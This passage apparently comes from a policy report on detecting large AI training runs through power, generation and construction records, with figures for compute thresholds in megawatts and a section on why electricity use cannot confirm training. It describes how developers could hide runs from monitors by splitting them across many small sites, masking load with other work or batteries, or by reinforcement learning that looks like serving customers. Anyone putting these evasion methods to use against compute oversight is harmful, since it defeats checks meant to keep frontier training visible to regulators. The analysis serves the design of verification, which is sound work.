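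Construction still gives some notice. On 23 November 2026 a Galaxy subsidiary registered another building at Helios, with a cost of $1.3 billion and a completion date of June 2028, according to Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026). That single public record gave about 19 months' warning. A government trying to hide a project would not publish such a record, but it would find it harder to hide the building and its cooling equipment.

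Generation records can also reveal power stations that supply computers directly. The EIA studied five small American stations where cryptocurrency mining had begun. Their combined output rose sharply from 2021, as did the share used on site. A monitor with access to similar records could notice that a captive power station had started supplying computers, even if none of the electricity passed through the public grid.

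In most countries those records are incomplete or secret, and even American data have gaps. The Congressional Research Service describes two bills, the Clean Cloud Act and the Data Center Transparency Act, on what mines and data centres must report and how often. Without such a law, a list of American mines must rely largely on what owners tell investors, and owners have an incentive to report large figures.

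The choice of threshold is a more serious problem. A leading run needs more megawatts each year, but a monitor enforcing a fixed limit on training compute has to look for smaller power loads, because chips become about 40% more efficient each year. If the limit were Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a three-month run at the limit would need roughly 83 MW of IT power with GB200 systems, 60 MW with chips 40% more efficient, and about 43 MW a year after that. Running for six months instead would halve each figure.

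The number of candidates grows quickly as the threshold falls. A site needs only 60–70 MW of facility power to support 50 MW of IT power, and by the same exponential formula about half of the 101 mines in the EIA's data had that much. Ordinary factories and commercial data centres would also qualify. Splitting a run among sites also adds candidates, because each site needs less power. Epoch AI mentions that a run could use more than 1,000 very small data centres but sees little advantage in it, "except perhaps for concealing them".

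The list can therefore help a monitor find attempts to match the largest training runs, which need hundreds of megawatts and are hard to hide. It is much less useful for enforcing a compute limit near or below the amount used to train today's leading models.

### Why megawatts cannot show training

A monitor who learns that a converted smelter is drawing a steady 400 MW can't tell from that alone whether its computers are training one model, running hundreds of experiments, or answering questions from the public. Epoch AI classes all of these sites as AI data centres because the same buildings and chips can do any of this work. The campus could also be running four separate 100 MW jobs, none of them close to the size of a leading run.

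The pattern of power use over time is a better clue to a training run than the total. Training loads are fairly predictable, according to Epoch AI, while serving users and doing research makes the load fluctuate far more. Nearly constant power use for three months would be a reason to look more closely. But a smelter's power use is also steady, and a developer could disguise a training run by doing other work on the same campus or by using batteries to change the pattern of its draw from the grid.

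Newer training methods make training even harder to distinguish from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be generating the model's attempts at a task, which is nearly the same work as answering a customer's question. From outside the site, hours of such training could look much like heavy chatbot use.

Megawatts are also an unreliable measure of training capacity. The campus at Horinger has less than half as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as Colossus 2, so two sites that use the same amount of electricity could differ by more than a factor of two in what they can train. To establish that a large run took place, an inspector would need to know which chips were installed, how the network connected them, and which of them worked on the same job and for how long. The inspector could get that information only from the operator's records or from equipment on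 the site.

Power capacity is much more reliable for ruling sites out than for confirming that they could host a run. If Rotherham's connection can deliver only about 97 MW, the site can't run 300 MW of computers, whatever chips or software it uses, unless someone builds new lines or generators. Monitors could look for these in satellite or aerial images and reserve inspections for the sites that remain.
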